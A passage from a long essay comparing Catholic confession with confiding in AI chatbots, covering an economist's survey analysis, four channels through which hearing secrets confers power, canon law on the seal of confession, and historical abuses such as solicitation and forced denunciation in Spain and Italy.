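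The Milan records give another reason to doubt that confession taught most people to monitor their own minds. Borromeo made parish priests meet every month to discuss hard cases. According to de Boer, they talked a lot about moneylending and the return of stolen goods, and hardly at all about sinful thoughts. If confession did teach people to monitor their own minds, it probably did so among the devout minority who went every week or month.

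### An economist's test

In *Specialization and Rent-Seeking in Moral Enforcement* (2009), Benito Arruñada treats the confessor as a specialist who helps people keep moral rules. Specialists usually do a job better than amateurs, but clients can't easily check their work, so specialists may serve themselves. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. For confession, Arruñada lists sexual access, inheritances and the promotion of the priest's own ideology. He argues that the Church added safeguards as confession became more specialized, and that the benefits could outweigh the losses. The economists Ekelund, Hébert and Tollison argue, more harshly, that confession served to extract money.

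Arruñada tested the two views using a 1994 survey of 4,554 Catholics in Indiana. The survey covered how often they went to confession, prayed and attended mass, how actively they helped the poor, and how much money they gave to the Church. If confession only extracts money, people who confess often should give the Church more but help the poor no more than others do. If it also improves conduct, they should do more of both.

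The main analysis used 2,733 people and adjusted for education, income, sex, age and marital status. The answers were on different scales, so Arruñada converted them into standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. In the table, 0.13 means that people one standard deviation above average in confession were 0.13 standard deviations above average in helping the poor.

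| Religious practice | Helping the poor | Giving to the Church |
|---|---|---|
| Confession | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Prayer | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Attending mass | −0.01 | 0.36 |

People who confessed more often also reported helping the poor more, while attending mass made no detectable difference to how much people helped. Mass attendance was about nine times as strongly linked to donations as confession was. These results are evidence against the view that confession mainly extracts money, at least in modern Indiana.

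However, generous people may simply be more inclined both to confess and to help. To deal with this, Arruñada used a method called instrumental variables. He looked only at the differences in adults' religious practice that their childhood practice could predict, since a person's present generosity can't have caused those. The estimate for confession and helping the poor jumped to 1.37, with a standard error of 0.77. The 95% range is therefore:

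1.37 ± 1.96 × 0.77 = −0.14 to 2.88

That range includes zero. The childhood habit also barely predicted the adult one, which makes the method work poorly, and devout parents may have taught their children generosity directly. The survey therefore shows that confession correlates with reported good works, but not that one causes the other.

### Four channels of power

These accounts describe at least four ways in which hearing secrets can give someone power. Each leaves different traces.

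Exposure is the power to reveal a secret, or to threaten to. If this power is real, we would expect people with a lot to lose to give in to demands from those they have confided in, and to prefer confiding in strangers. Cases of people giving in are hard to count because victims who have paid for silence rarely complain. The Milanese who went to another priest are weak evidence of this power, since they may only have wanted a lighter penance.

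A person who knows someone's private life can also give them more persuasive advice, a power called steering. If steering occurs, an adviser who knows a person's secrets should change more of their decisions than an adviser who doesn't. If the informed adviser abuses this power, those decisions should also shift in the adviser's favour. The Indiana survey is at most weak evidence of steering, and in a direction that most people would welcome. Experiments with chatbots can test for steering much better.

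Gatekeeping means making something people need conditional on disclosure, as the Church did with Communion. If people can get the same thing without disclosing, they are likely to disclose less. The recent history of confession fits this. Arruñada cites estimates that about half of American Catholics met the duty to confess annually in the 1990s, when the Church let those who ignored it remain members. He attributes the long decline in confession mainly to better education and the rising cost of priests' time. More educated Catholics in his data confessed slightly less often, which gives his explanation some support, but weaker enforcement could also have caused the decline.

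Finally, an institution can learn about a whole population by hearing many people's secrets. One would expect an institution with this knowledge to change its general policies in response to problems that nobody had reported publicly. Something like this happened in Milan, where priests had to refer certain sins, such as incest, blasphemy and counterfeiting, to the archbishop's officials. The officials used these cases to adjust their policy, which then appeared in edicts and instructions. But they saw only the problem cases that priests passed on to them.

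### How a chatbot company differs from a confessor

Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish two ways of losing privacy. In "weak access", someone or something acquires information about a person. "Strong access" also requires another mind to perceive or understand it. It is an open question whether a chatbot could ever count as such a mind. D'Amato (2024) asks the related question of what it would take for ChatGPT to be a subject in Foucault's sense.

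Of the four channels, only exposure normally needs a person who can be shocked by the secret. Weak access is enough for the other three. Christopher Register and his colleagues, for example, describe an algorithm that turns down a mortgage application based on personal data that nobody has read.

Unlike confession, chatbot use is voluntary. This makes gatekeeping much weaker, although it could return if, say, an insurer made customers describe their symptoms to a chatbot before they could see a doctor. But people may well reveal more when they aren't forced to talk. A Milanese parishioner who had to confess before Easter had good reason to leave things out. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn't Feel Like Surveillance at All*, compares chatbots to a maid who sees the lipstick on her employer's collar because he doesn't think of her as someone he needs to hide it from. Register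 and colleagues add that people disclose more as their interactions with a chatbot come to resemble a relationship. More disclosure gives a company more material for steering users and building aggregate knowledge.

A chatbot conversation also leaves a record. Sluhovsky points out that a confessor had to forget what he heard, whereas a spiritual director had to remember it. A chatbot with a memory feature is also more like the director in this respect. The record makes exposure more dangerous because a log is evidence, while a gossiping priest had only his word against the penitent's. It also makes it far easier to search many people's secrets at once. One advantage for users is that they can prove what the chatbot told them, but a penitent had no record of a confessor's terrible advice.

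Records also allow software to infer things the user never said. Confession may be the wrong comparison for this, since penitents knew what they had told the priest. *To Understand Today's Global Data Economy, Look to the Middle Ages* (Saltzman, 2019) compares data companies with the God of early medieval belief, who knew every human secret while his own remained hidden. That comparison fits inference better than confession does, but it fits less well when a user chooses to tell a chatbot a secret, such as an affair.

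The number of listeners also matters. The Church had thousands of confessors, and the archbishops of Milan struggled to get them all to give the same advice. Carlo Borromeo ordered confessors to help stamp out superstition in the 1560s and 1570s, but in the 1590s the priests around the village of Sforzatica still tolerated a peasant named Bartolomeo Locatello, who practised magical healing. Nothing changed until an official from Milan happened to hear of it, and he then needed a long meeting to persuade the local clergy that the cure was superstitious. A chatbot company can change the advice it gives to hundreds of millions of people with one update. Concentrating disclosures in one company therefore greatly increases its potential to steer people and to learn about them in aggregate. It may also reduce the risk of gossip about individuals, because a company's employees rarely know the users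 and have less reason to talk about them than a village priest had.

Companies can't forgive sins, so they lack much of the confessor's leverage. A priest could tell a thief that he would remain unforgiven until he returned the money. A chatbot can advise him to return it, but he can close the app and keep the money, or reword the question until he gets a more comfortable answer. Because a company can't offer absolution, it has more reason to please people than to correct them.

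The last difference is how well people can judge the listener's motives. Priest and penitent shared a creed, so a penitent who knew the Church's teaching had some chance of noticing when a confessor demanded something improper. Chatbot users often can't tell which parts of a reply serve the company. In *New Paper on ChatGPT's "Praise/Prompt Envelope" and How It Keeps You Talking*, Grosser describes a pattern he identified with Søren Pold, in which ChatGPT praises the user and then suggests a next step, which keeps the conversation going. Their work is a critical reading of the interface and doesn't measure how much longer people stay as a result.

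*ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds* (Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's warning that the logic of money and administration could take over ("colonize") the everyday world in which people reach understanding by talking. Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe note that chatbots are spreading from work into private life and turning from tools into indispensable companions. Even tools built for religious use may not be based on the user's creed. *AI as a Companion for Spiritual Reflection* (2026), for example, discusses systems that guide reflection through structured dialogue without teaching doctrine.

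A commercial motive is narrower than a religious one, though. Borromeo wanted to save souls, so he cared how people danced and what they did at Carnival. A company mostly wants its customers to keep paying, and it may lose them if it betrays them. It is therefore less likely than the Church to try to reform people's whole lives, and more likely to steer them towards spending more time or money.

### Is secrecy enough?

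The strongest argument against relying on confidentiality comes from Foucault's theory. If the listener's power lies in questioning people and shaping how they see themselves, the listener has that power whether or not the secret gets out. A chatbot that deleted every conversation could still teach a lonely man to think of himself as unlovable, or to ask it before making any decision. *Digital Governmentality* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to ChatGPT and similar systems, arguing that they quietly shape behaviour and determine what counts as true. The argument is philosophical, and measuring how much users change would take experiments.

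Secrecy can even increase this power, because people say more when they feel safe. According to de Boer, Carlo Borromeo's cousin Federico, a later archbishop, understood that the promise of confidentiality gave the Church's servants access to the private lives of all its adult members. He also saw that it stopped his officials from checking what penitents had said. In Catholic religious orders, members often had to reveal their consciences to the superiors who ruled them, in addition to going to confession. A superior could use what he heard to run a monk's life without repeating it to anyone. Arruñada reports that this disclosure to superiors often led to abusive control, until a papal decree of 1890 drastically limited it.

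The main reply to Foucault is that people get relief and help from confiding in someone. Rittgers (2017), in *The Age of Reform as an Age of Consolation*, argues that historians have paid too much attention to discipline and too little to comfort, and describes confession as an attempt to ease a guilty conscience. Arruñada makes a similar point about demand. Many Protestant churches kept voluntary confession for centuries after the Reformation, and in 2005 a website was charging $15 a month to help people with their guilt, which people would be unlikely to pay if the service only oppressed them.

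Foucault could answer that centuries of training had made people want to confess. That may be partly true, but if reluctance and enthusiasm both count as signs of domination, no behaviour could disprove the theory.

Foucault's history suggests a better test, which is that good advice should leave people more able to manage alone. Dolezal explains that Foucault contrasted monks, who owed permanent obedience, with the pupils of ancient philosophers, who took a teacher's guidance for a time to learn to govern themselves. A chatbot company could check its logs to see whether users who ask about a quarrel or a fear eventually stop asking, and whether they then handle the next one without help.

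## Church law: the rules that bound the confessor

Besides requiring secrecy, Church lawyers wrote rules over eight centuries that barred confessors from using what they heard, set out who may hear whose confession, and regulated the design of the confessional. Outsiders can easily check whether some of these rules are followed, but others depend almost entirely on the priest's conscience.

### The canon of 1215

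The yearly duty to confess and the seal of confession both appear in one short rule of Church law, canon 21 of the Fourth Lateran Council. The first half, as translated in the Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran IV*, required lay people to confess each year to their own parish priest, do the penance he set, and take Communion at Easter. Those who did not faced exclusion from the Church in life and burial without Christian rites at death. The council wanted the decree read out often so that nobody could plead ignorance.

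Anyone who wanted to confess to another priest first needed the parish priest's permission. This made the duty to confess easy to enforce, because one man knew who had come. It also meant that a woman who wanted to avoid her parish priest had to ask him for permission.

The second half restrains the priest. He had to question people as a skilled doctor would, asking about the circumstances of each sin, and he was forbidden to make the sinner known "by word, sign, or any other manner". If he needed advice, he could ask a wiser colleague, provided he left out the name. Companies take the same precaution when they strip names from chat logs. In both cases, the remaining details may still identify the person. In a village of 200 people, the sin alone might have been enough.

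Under the council's rule, a priest who revealed a confession lost his office and had to do penance in a strict monastery for the rest of his life. According to Catholic Answers' *Law of the Seal of Confession* (2019), the lawyer Gratian had already included the duty of secrecy in his collection of Church law in about 1151. There, a priest who broke it lost his office and became a disgraced wanderer for life. The council's stated purpose for the monastery was penance, but confinement also kept the priest from carrying a parish's secrets from town to town.

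The two halves of the canon depend on each other. Requiring people to tell their secrets gives every confessor something to misuse, and people who expect gossip will leave things out. Cardinal Mauro Piacenza (2021), head of the Apostolic Penitentiary, similarly warned in *What is the Seal of Confession?* that the number of Catholics who go to confession "could nosedive" if they lost confidence in the seal.

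### Direct and indirect breach

The present code of canon law dates from 1983. Its canon 983 protects penitents from exposure by forbidding a confessor to betray them "in words or in any manner and for any reason" (IntraText, *Code of Canon Law*).

A priest can break the seal directly, by repeating what a particular person confessed, or indirectly. According to an old encyclopedia article on the Catholic reference site New Advent, an indirect breach can be any sign or action, or any information based on what he heard. If a priest starts locking the vestry whenever one parishioner comes in, other people may correctly guess what that parishioner confessed, even if the priest says nothing. Catholic Answers quotes a subtler example from a council at Durham in 1220, which forbade priests to tell people "I know what manner of men ye are". The remark names nobody and mentions no sin, but everyone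 present who has confessed to the priest may hear it as a threat.

The Apostolic Penitentiary says the seal covers minor faults, sins that are already public, and other people's sins that came up in the confession. The duty of secrecy also binds interpreters, eavesdroppers, and any bishop whom the confessor has asked for authority to absolve an especially grave sin.

The seal of confession does not cover everything people tell a priest. William Lyndwood, a fifteenth-century English Church lawyer, discussed a man who tells his priest about a debt. Even if the man called this a confession, it was not one, and the priest had to answer if a judge properly asked about it. By that standard, most of what people tell chatbots about their jobs and routines would fall outside the seal.

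Lyndwood also reported a dispute about penitents who say they are going to kill someone. Some lawyers would have let the priest warn a person who could help. Others argued that a man who still plans to sin is not really confessing. Lyndwood preferred the stricter view that the priest should try to talk the man out of it and could tell the bishop to watch over his flock more carefully, but could do nothing that gave the man away.

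The Church has become stricter about whether a penitent can release the priest from the seal. New Advent still accepts that a penitent may do so. Lyndwood accepted this too, but only if the penitent told the priest the matter again outside confession. The Penitentiary now rules out any release. This has a practical advantage, because a judge or a jealous husband could otherwise press the penitent to consent.

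Canon 1550, in the rules on witnesses in IntraText's *Code of Canon Law*, applies the same idea to Church trials. A priest cannot testify about a confession even if the penitent asks him to, and the court must ignore anything anyone overheard from it. The privilege that Sam Altman wants for conversations with AI would give roughly the same protection as this canon, but it would not supply the other rules on the list.

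### Using a secret without revealing it

Canon 984 forbids a confessor to use what he has heard in confession to the penitent's detriment, "even when any danger of revelation is excluded". Suppose a priest learns in confession that a builder cheats his customers, and quietly hires someone else to mend the church roof. The priest has revealed nothing, but he has broken the rule because the builder lost a job by confessing. This purpose limit restricts how the confessor himself acts on what he hears, which a secrecy rule cannot do.

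Canon lawyers usually trace the limit on using knowledge from confession to two decrees. In 1593 Pope Clement VIII warned the superiors of religious orders not to govern with such knowledge. The Holy Office, the Vatican department that policed doctrine, issued the second decree in 1682. According to New Advent, this decree barred confessors from any use of the knowledge that would displease the penitent, even if doing nothing would displease him more. A priest who knew from confession that a charity's treasurer was a gambler could not take the cash box away from him, even to save him from prison. The decree therefore ruled out the excuse that the confessor was acting for the penitent's own good, which is the excuse a well-meaning chatbot company would be most likely to offer.

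Canon 984 now refers to detriment instead of displeasure, which leaves room to argue about uses that the penitent would dislike but that do no harm. The Catechism is stricter than either wording and forbids a confessor to use anything he learns in confession about penitents' lives.

The second part of canon 984 bars people in authority from using knowledge of sins heard in confession, no matter when they heard it, "in any manner for external governance". A bishop may not govern using what people confessed to him when he was a curate. Since the rule does not mention harm, it seems to cover favours as well as punishments. Read literally, it would also forbid what the archbishop's officials did in Milan when they adjusted their policy to the cases that confessors had referred to them.

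A priest is supposed to steer people during confession, and the canon does not limit the advice he gives there. He may not arrange their lives for them outside confession.

### Separate roles, a grille and no recordings

The code also tries to keep certain people from learning things in confession that they would find hard to ignore. Under canon 985, a seminary rector and the priest in charge of novices (new members of a religious order) may not hear the confessions of students who live in the same house, unless a student freely asks in a particular case. This rule addresses the same abuse as the papal decree of 1890 on superiors in religious orders.

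This separation is narrow. Canon 968 gives every parish priest the power to hear confessions in his parish, so he may hear the confession of an organist he employs. Canon 984 would then be the organist's only protection against losing her job over something she confessed.

Carlo Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, promoted a physical barrier between priest and penitent. His 1577 instructions on church buildings called for a wooden confessional with a partition and a small grille to speak through, mainly to prevent touching and solicitation. Canon 964 still requires bishops to make sure that confessionals with a fixed grate are always available in an open place. A grille does not stop a priest from gossiping afterwards, but it has the advantage that an inspector can check it without learning what anyone confessed. Much the same is true of the separation of roles.

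Tape recorders created a new danger to the secrecy of confession. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Decree regarding the excommunication of those who divulge confessions* (1988) imposed automatic excommunication on anyone who recorded a confession or broadcast it. The decree also covered simulated confessions, such as one in which a journalist invents a sin to see how the priest reacts. Since 2021 the penalty has depended on how serious the offence is, and a priest can lose his clerical status.

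A chat log is the kind of record that this rule is meant to prevent. The Church bans recording a confession as well as leaking the recording, and nobody can steal a recording that was never made or obtain it with a court order.

### Penalties and enforcement

The Vatican (2021) set out the current penalties in canon 1386 when it revised Church criminal law. A confessor who directly breaks the seal is automatically excommunicated from that moment, without a trial, and only the Holy See can lift the penalty. For an indirect breach, the punishment depends on the gravity of the offence. An interpreter or eavesdropper who reveals what was confessed also faces punishment, which can include excommunication.

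The canon does not mention a priest who misuses a confession without revealing it. A bishop could perhaps prosecute him under canon 1378, the general offence of abusing a Church office, but the time limit for prosecution is normally seven years, compared with 20 for a breach of the seal. The rule against misuse, which matters most when a listener keeps quiet and acts on what he knows, therefore has the weakest sanction.

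The automatic excommunication of a priest who breaks the seal can stay secret. Under canon 1357, he may confess the offence to another priest, who can lift the excommunication if the offender would find it hard to wait for the proper authority to act. The offender or his confessor must then apply to that authority within a month, and the confessor can do so "without mention of a name". Rome can therefore deal with the offence without learning who committed it. A devout priest would take the penalty very seriously, but it might not change the behaviour of one who did not believe in it.

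If somebody complains, the case goes to the external forum. Under the Vatican's *Norms Regarding Delicts Reserved to the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith* (2021; "delicts" are offences), the bishop first investigates any report that seems plausible. He then passes the case to the Congregation, the successor of the Holy Office, which either takes it over or tells him how to proceed. The judges are normally priests with a degree in canon law. The Congregation can waive the 20-year limit in individual cases. An earlier revision of the norms added indirect breaches and malicious recordings to the offences the Congregation handles, according to *Normae de gravioribus delictis*, a text from the American bishops' conference (USCCB).

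The clear strength of these arrangements is that a local bishop who would rather protect a popular priest has to report the case to an office that does not depend on him. But everyone involved in judging the priest belongs to the same Church, and they are usually priests too.

### The reasons the Church gives

The Apostolic Penitentiary published its 2019 Note, a formal statement on the seal of confession, when sexual abuse scandals had led some governments to consider making priests report what they heard in confession. Its main argument is that the priest hears a confession "not as man, but as God", in Thomas Aquinas's words, and so as a man he does not know what the penitent told him. On this view, he could swear in good conscience that he does not know it.

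This gives the priest some unusual duties. He may not deliberately recall a confession, and must suppress any memory of it that comes back to him. If he meets the penitent the next day, he may not bring the subject up without explicit permission. He also may not make absolution conditional on the penitent going to the police. If the penitent is the victim of a crime, the priest should explain how to report it.

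The Note also gives a reason for secrecy that does not depend on belief in the sacrament. Penitents' consciences are not free unless they are certain, at any time, that the conversation will stay secret. This would apply to any confidant. Unlike a priest, who can only try to forget, a company can delete the text.

People who want to protect chatbot users can borrow a purpose limit or a separation of roles from church law without claiming that a chatbot hears anyone in the name of God. Piacenza would still object to the comparison, since he insisted that nobody should compare the seal of confession even with a doctor's duty of secrecy. He feared that legislators would apply the exceptions to professional secrecy to confession as well, which is a reasonable fear from the Church's point of view.

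### A rector and a student

An example shows how the rules fit together. Marco, who is studying for the priesthood, confesses to the rector of his seminary that he has been drinking heavily for two years and lying about it. The rector concludes that Marco is unfit to be a priest.

Because of canon 985, the rector should seldom be in this position. If Marco did ask for him, though, the rector can advise him during the confession to leave and get treatment. He can refuse absolution if Marco does not intend to stop. If Marco is clearly sorry, canon 980 requires the rector to absolve him, so the rector can't withhold absolution until Marco resigns. After the confession, the rector has to run the seminary as if it had never happened.

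| What the rector does next | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the bishop what Marco confessed | Canon 983, direct breach | Automatic excommunication |
| Asks a colleague to check Marco's room for bottles | Canon 983, indirect breach | Penalty according to gravity |
| Votes against Marco's ordination and gives no reason | Canon 984 | No specific penalty |
| Moves Marco to an easier course out of pity | Canon 984, as a use in government | No specific penalty |
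| Offers to testify when Marco appeals against dismissal | Canon 1550 | The court cannot hear him on the confession |
| Presses students to confess to him in future | Canon 985 | No specific penalty |

The rector can still urge Marco to come to his office and tell him the same thing there, and if Marco agrees, the rector can act on what he says there. The seal also does not cover what a priest learns elsewhere. If a tutor reports that Marco smelled of whisky at morning prayers, the rector may treat the report as he would treat one about any other student. But he may not know whether he would have taken the tutor so seriously without the confession.

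The Church accepts the risk that, if nobody else notices the drinking, the bishop will ordain a man who should not be a priest and a parish will suffer for it. That risk would have been easier to avoid if Marco had gone to a different confessor, because the rector could then have trusted his own suspicions.

### Why breaches are hard to prove

Marco would find it almost impossible to prove that the rector misused his confession by silently voting against him. Under Canon 1321, as the Vatican publishes it, people are presumed innocent and can be punished only for an external violation of the law. The vote is external, but only the rector knows the reason for it, and Marco might never suspect that his confession was involved.

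Revealing a secret leaves more of a trace than using it silently, but often not enough to prove who talked. If Marco's drinking becomes common knowledge, the rector may have talked, but so may the friend who bought the bottles. Only two people were present at the confession, and neither wrote anything down. The ban on using anything overheard protects penitents, but it could also deprive a court of testimony from a bystander who overheard the confession and later heard the priest repeat it.

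The ban on recordings applies to "any person", so on a literal reading, a woman who secretly recorded a priest soliciting her in confession would herself be committing an offence.

If a penitent accuses a priest of giving outrageous advice, the priest can't describe the conversation to defend himself. Even "she never told me that" would disclose something about it. New Advent therefore tells penitents who talk about their confessions not to blame the confessor, "since the latter cannot defend himself". This rule protects bad confessors as well as good ones. The Vatican norms make a defence harder still by withholding the name of the accuser or penitent from the priest and his lawyer unless that person agrees. They require judges to weigh the accuser's credibility and preserve the right of defence, but they don't explain how a priest can defend himself when he can't discuss the conversation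 and might not know who it was with.

The code is also meant to protect priests from false accusations of solicitation. Under canon 1390, anyone who makes one automatically loses access to the sacraments. Under canon 982, no priest may absolve the accuser until the accuser has formally withdrawn the charge. Like the excommunication of a confessor, these penalties work best on people who believe in them. They might also frighten a truthful victim who doubts that anyone will believe her.

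People outside the Vatican can't easily count how many priests have been tried for breaking the seal, because the 2021 norms place these trials under the pontifical secret, a strict form of official confidentiality. The norms exempt child abuse cases from this secrecy. A small number of known convictions could therefore mean that priests keep the seal, that victims rarely find out when a priest breaks it, or that the records are secret.

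The older laws are no better a guide to what priests did. The council of 1215 admitted that an earlier ban on holding several parishes at once had produced "little or no fruit". Bishops repeated its rule on the seal at Oxford in 1222 and Exeter in 1287, perhaps because priests kept talking, or perhaps because councils routinely copied out important rules. The Durham council warned priests not to reveal confessions out of anger, hatred or fear of death. It may have had real cases in mind, but the same phrases appear in a later English decree and could be a formula.

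Some recent evidence suggests that Church superiors do break the purpose limit. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Note of the Apostolic Penitentiary* (2019) links the Note to a speech Pope Francis gave that March. Francis said there that he had noticed superiors in some Church groups using matters from the internal forum to make decisions in the external one, and he called this a sin against the dignity of the person who had trusted the priest. He gave no names or numbers and admitted that he was improvising one of his examples. Still, a pope had little reason to invent the problem, which Clement VIII had tried to stop in 1593.

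## Trial and state archives: how confession was abused

Confessions left no transcripts, so historians have to rely on other records. O'Banion's *The Sacrament of Penance and Religious Life in Golden Age Spain* draws on manuals for confessors and penitents, the rules of local Church councils, and the files of the Inquisition (the Church courts that prosecuted heresy). Court files mostly concern confessions that went wrong. Together with government orders and letters, they document five kinds of abuse. In most of them, the priest did harm without telling anyone what he had heard.

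### Solicitation in Spain

Solicitation was a confessor's use of confession to seek sex with a penitent. Bishops' courts originally tried Spanish priests for it, and they were lenient. In 1535 one court found the charges against a parish priest named Valdelamar fully proved. One woman had testified that he repeatedly used violence on her in the church. The court confined him to his church for thirty days, fined him ten ducats plus costs and sent him back to his parish.

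In 1561 Pope Pius IV gave the Spanish Inquisition power over cases of solicitation, in which priests made sexual advances in connection with confession. Because the Inquisition was a court for heresy, its lawyers argued that nobody with sound beliefs would abuse a sacrament in this way. The offence therefore depended on a link to the sacrament, whatever the priest had done to the woman. In 1762 a tribunal opened a file on a friar who had asked his niece for a kiss while they sat talking in a confessional. In Mexico City in 1807, a woman came to the priest Pedro Mendizábal to finish a long confession. He told her he was too busy to hear it, then put his arms round her and offered to support her as his mistress. Most of the theologians who advised the tribunal concluded that this was not solicitation.

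The Church relied on victims to report priests who used confession to abuse them. The seal of confession prevented a woman's next confessor from reporting the abuser for her, but from 1571 the Spanish Inquisition forbade the confessor to absolve her until she promised to denounce the abuser. In 1622 Pope Gregory XV required confessors everywhere to tell such penitents to report the offender, and Benedict XIV renewed the rule in his 1741 constitution *Sacramentum Poenitentiae*. Most denunciations in the Spanish files came about through a later confessor, often five or ten years after the abuse.

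Many priests had protected themselves by absolving the women they seduced, so that no other confessor would hear of the offence and tell the women to report them. In his constitution, Benedict also made such an absolution void unless the woman was dying and no other priest was available, and he excommunicated any priest who attempted it. According to New Advent, he also added a lifelong ban on celebrating Mass to the penalties for solicitation. Spanish tribunals began to mention the excommunication in their sentences, but the number of trials did not fall.

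A woman who denounced a priest had to describe his words and acts in detail to an official, and later confirm her account in front of two more men. The court withheld her name from the priest, but in a small town he could usually guess it. Ana Martínez accused Vicente Palmer, a priest in Játiva, of soliciting her. In 1631, while two courts argued over which should try him, he went home and announced from the pulpit that anyone who accused a clergyman was excommunicated. He refused to hear the witnesses' confessions, especially Martínez's. The town was in uproar, and one man died without confession. Palmer could punish the witnesses by refusing them the sacrament, without revealing anyone's sins.

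A woman who denounced her confessor often achieved nothing. From about 1580 the Inquisition normally wanted two independent denunciations before it would arrest a priest, although for most other offences one witness was enough. After a first complaint, officials wrote to the other tribunals to ask whether they had an earlier one. If none did, they filed the complaint and waited. In 1734 María Theresa Terrasa reported that the friar Agustín Solves had assaulted her in a room behind the altar after hearing her confession. The tribunal put her complaint aside until a nun accused him fourteen years later. The Jesuit Feliciano Martínez drew complaints in 1767, 1771, 1784 and 1800.

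Henry Charles Lea's tallies from the Inquisition's records show how much depends on whether one counts accusations or trials.

| Records | What they count | Solicitation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo, 1575–1610 | all cases: 1,134 | 52 |
| Toledo, 1648–1794 | completed cases, including 100 for sorcery and 62 for bigamy | 68 |
| Barcelona, a tour of inspection in 1597 | all cases: 88 | 10, of which 2 led to arrest |
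| Special registers of solicitation, 1723–1820 | accusations | 3,775 |

The last figure comes to about 39 accusations a year. Friars and other members of religious orders made up nearly three-quarters of the accused, partly because people preferred them as confessors. These numbers don't measure the true rate of abuse. When two women accused the friar Luis Aritio in 1695, he admitted to ten. In 1653 another friar, Hilario Caone, left Seville for Rome and told the Inquisition there that he had solicited about forty women, mostly with success. But some accusers may have misunderstood a confessor's questions, as Juan Antonio Llorente, an early historian of the Inquisition, believed. Lea found this implausible as a general explanation, because most women came forward only under pressure. In 1786 a nun in Játiva complained of indecent questions that the convent's regular confessor declared necessary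 and proper, and nobody can now tell which of them was right.

The number of denunciations also changed with the rules. In 1571 the Inquisition, fearing scandal, removed solicitation from the list of offences it read out in churches. Denunciations apparently fell, and the Inquisition put solicitation back on the list in 1576.

In *Sexuality in the Confessional*, Haliczer (1996) argues from the Spanish cases that the Counter-Reformation, the Church's campaign of renewal against Protestantism, helped foster solicitation. A review in *Choice*, quoted by Powell's, ranks the book as the most important on the subject since Lea's. More frequent confession would have given priests more opportunities, but a Church that had only recently begun to prosecute the offence seriously would also have found more of it. A rise in recorded cases therefore can't show whether solicitation itself became more common.

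The typical sentence barred the priest from hearing confessions, or at least women's confessions, and sent him to a monastery for some years. In 1578, after 49 people had testified against the friar Domingo de Revisto, the Toledo tribunal confined him to a remote convent for ten years. Sixty years later the Valladolid tribunal sentenced the friar Juan Gómez to six months of Friday fasts and banned him from hearing women's confessions. He had slept with one penitent for fifteen years in chapels used for confession. By contrast, in Seville in 1565 the Inquisition gave fourteen people a total of 1,900 lashes for the opinion that sex between unmarried people was not a mortal sin.

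Tribunals read priests' sentences behind closed doors, in front of other clergy, so that lay people would not hear them. By the late eighteenth century, a priest who reported himself before anyone else did could usually expect no punishment, and 32 of the 108 cases on one Madrid list began with such a report. The Holy Office still required secrecy in 1962, when it issued *Crimen Sollicitationis*, an instruction to bishops on how to try these cases, and told them to keep the document itself in their secret archives.

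Solicitation mainly involved steering, with some gatekeeping. In 1737 a nun in Alcalá, Sor María de Santa Rita, mentioned sexual temptations to a visiting confessor, who questioned her closely about them and then talked obscenely to her day after day. Other priests assured the women they propositioned that the act was not a serious sin, and penitents were used to accepting a confessor's word on what was sinful. The friar Gabriel Pantoja, who reported himself in 1720, had promised women absolution if they gave in. None of this broke the seal of confession, and the privacy that protected the penitent's secrets also hid what the priest was doing.

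### Absolution in return for a denunciation

The Inquisition in Rome also used absolution to find heretics. In 1559 its head, Michele Ghislieri, who later became Pope Pius V, forbade confessors to absolve anyone who knew, even by hearsay, of a heretic, a suspected heretic or an owner of banned books until they had made a formal denunciation. *Rapporti Inquisizione-Confessione*, an Italian collection of documents on the Inquisition and confession, includes this order and a 1598 edict that required all confessors to keep a copy of the rules and question their penitents diligently.

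Suppose a woman mentioned at her Easter confession that her brother owned a banned book. The seal kept the priest from reporting the brother, but he could refuse to absolve her until she reported him. Without absolution she was barred from Easter Communion and risked exclusion from the Church, so she went to the inquisitor herself. This gatekeeping formally left the seal intact, and it did the most harm to the brother, who had not confessed to anyone.

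A Spanish trial of 1525 shows how far such a denunciation could reach. On the way back to Madrid from a day in the country, a priest talked to his companions about the joys of the next life. Álvaro de Montalván, a man in his seventies, replied that we know what we have here but know nothing of the future. About six months later another member of the party happened to mention this in his Easter confession, and the confessor told him to denounce Montalván. The inquisitors arrested Montalván and searched their files. They found that in 1486, during a period of grace for people who came forward, he had admitted to some Jewish observances, and that their predecessors had let him go without a penance. They now made him confess that he had meant them, and sentenced him to prison for life, later changed to confinement at home. His old statement had done him no harm for 39 years, until the inquisitors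 had a reason to look it up. People who confide in a chatbot run a similar risk if the company keeps its logs.

Some Italian officials went further and tried to use confessors as spies. In a trial at Capua in 1564, the priest Santo Panebianco testified that the late archbishop, Fabio Arcella, had shown him a list of women's names and ordered him to hear their confessions, try to find out whether they were heretics and report back. Panebianco said that he refused at first, and that Arcella then commanded him to do it under his duty of obedience. If he did report what the women said, he directly broke the seal of confession. He was testifying in a heresy trial, so he had good reason to stress his reluctance.

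People who confessed their own heresy faced a similar demand for names. In 1558 the inquisitor for Naples, Giulio Pavesi, explained that before absolution one such penitent had to write down who had led him into error and whom he had discussed it with, then renounce his beliefs before a notary and two witnesses. A Jesuit letter to the cardinals of the Inquisition in 1562 objected that public renunciation forced penitents to reveal their sin to people who had known nothing about it. Eliseo Masini's *Sacro Arsenale*, a seventeenth-century manual for inquisitors, explained that a heretic absolved in the internal forum of confession, even by the Pope, could still be punished in the external forum.

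In 1564, Ghislieri reminded a Jesuit that a confessor believes everything he hears, whereas a judge always doubts the accused. The confessor's trust made confession useful to the judge.

This partnership is a central theme of the historian Adriano Prosperi's book *Tribunali della coscienza* (1996). According to Nobili Schiera's *Coscienze e politica* (1999), Prosperi disagrees with historians who stress the comfort that confession gave, and thinks that its close ties to the Inquisition strengthened the Church's policing of believers, at least in the early decades. In a later lecture, *L'Inquisizione romana e l'Italia*, Prosperi adds that Italian princes, who had no police forces of their own, were glad to leave the control of opinion to confessors and inquisitors. Cosimo I of Tuscany was afraid of what his subjects secretly believed, and wanted to know how many Communion wafers his churches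 gave out, in a crude attempt to learn about them as a whole.

The orders are good evidence of what the authorities wanted, but not of how many confessors obeyed or how many penitents learned to keep quiet about their relatives. Nobili Schiera notes, and Prosperi acknowledges, that the documents also contain little about the fears and obsessions that brought people, especially women, to confession.

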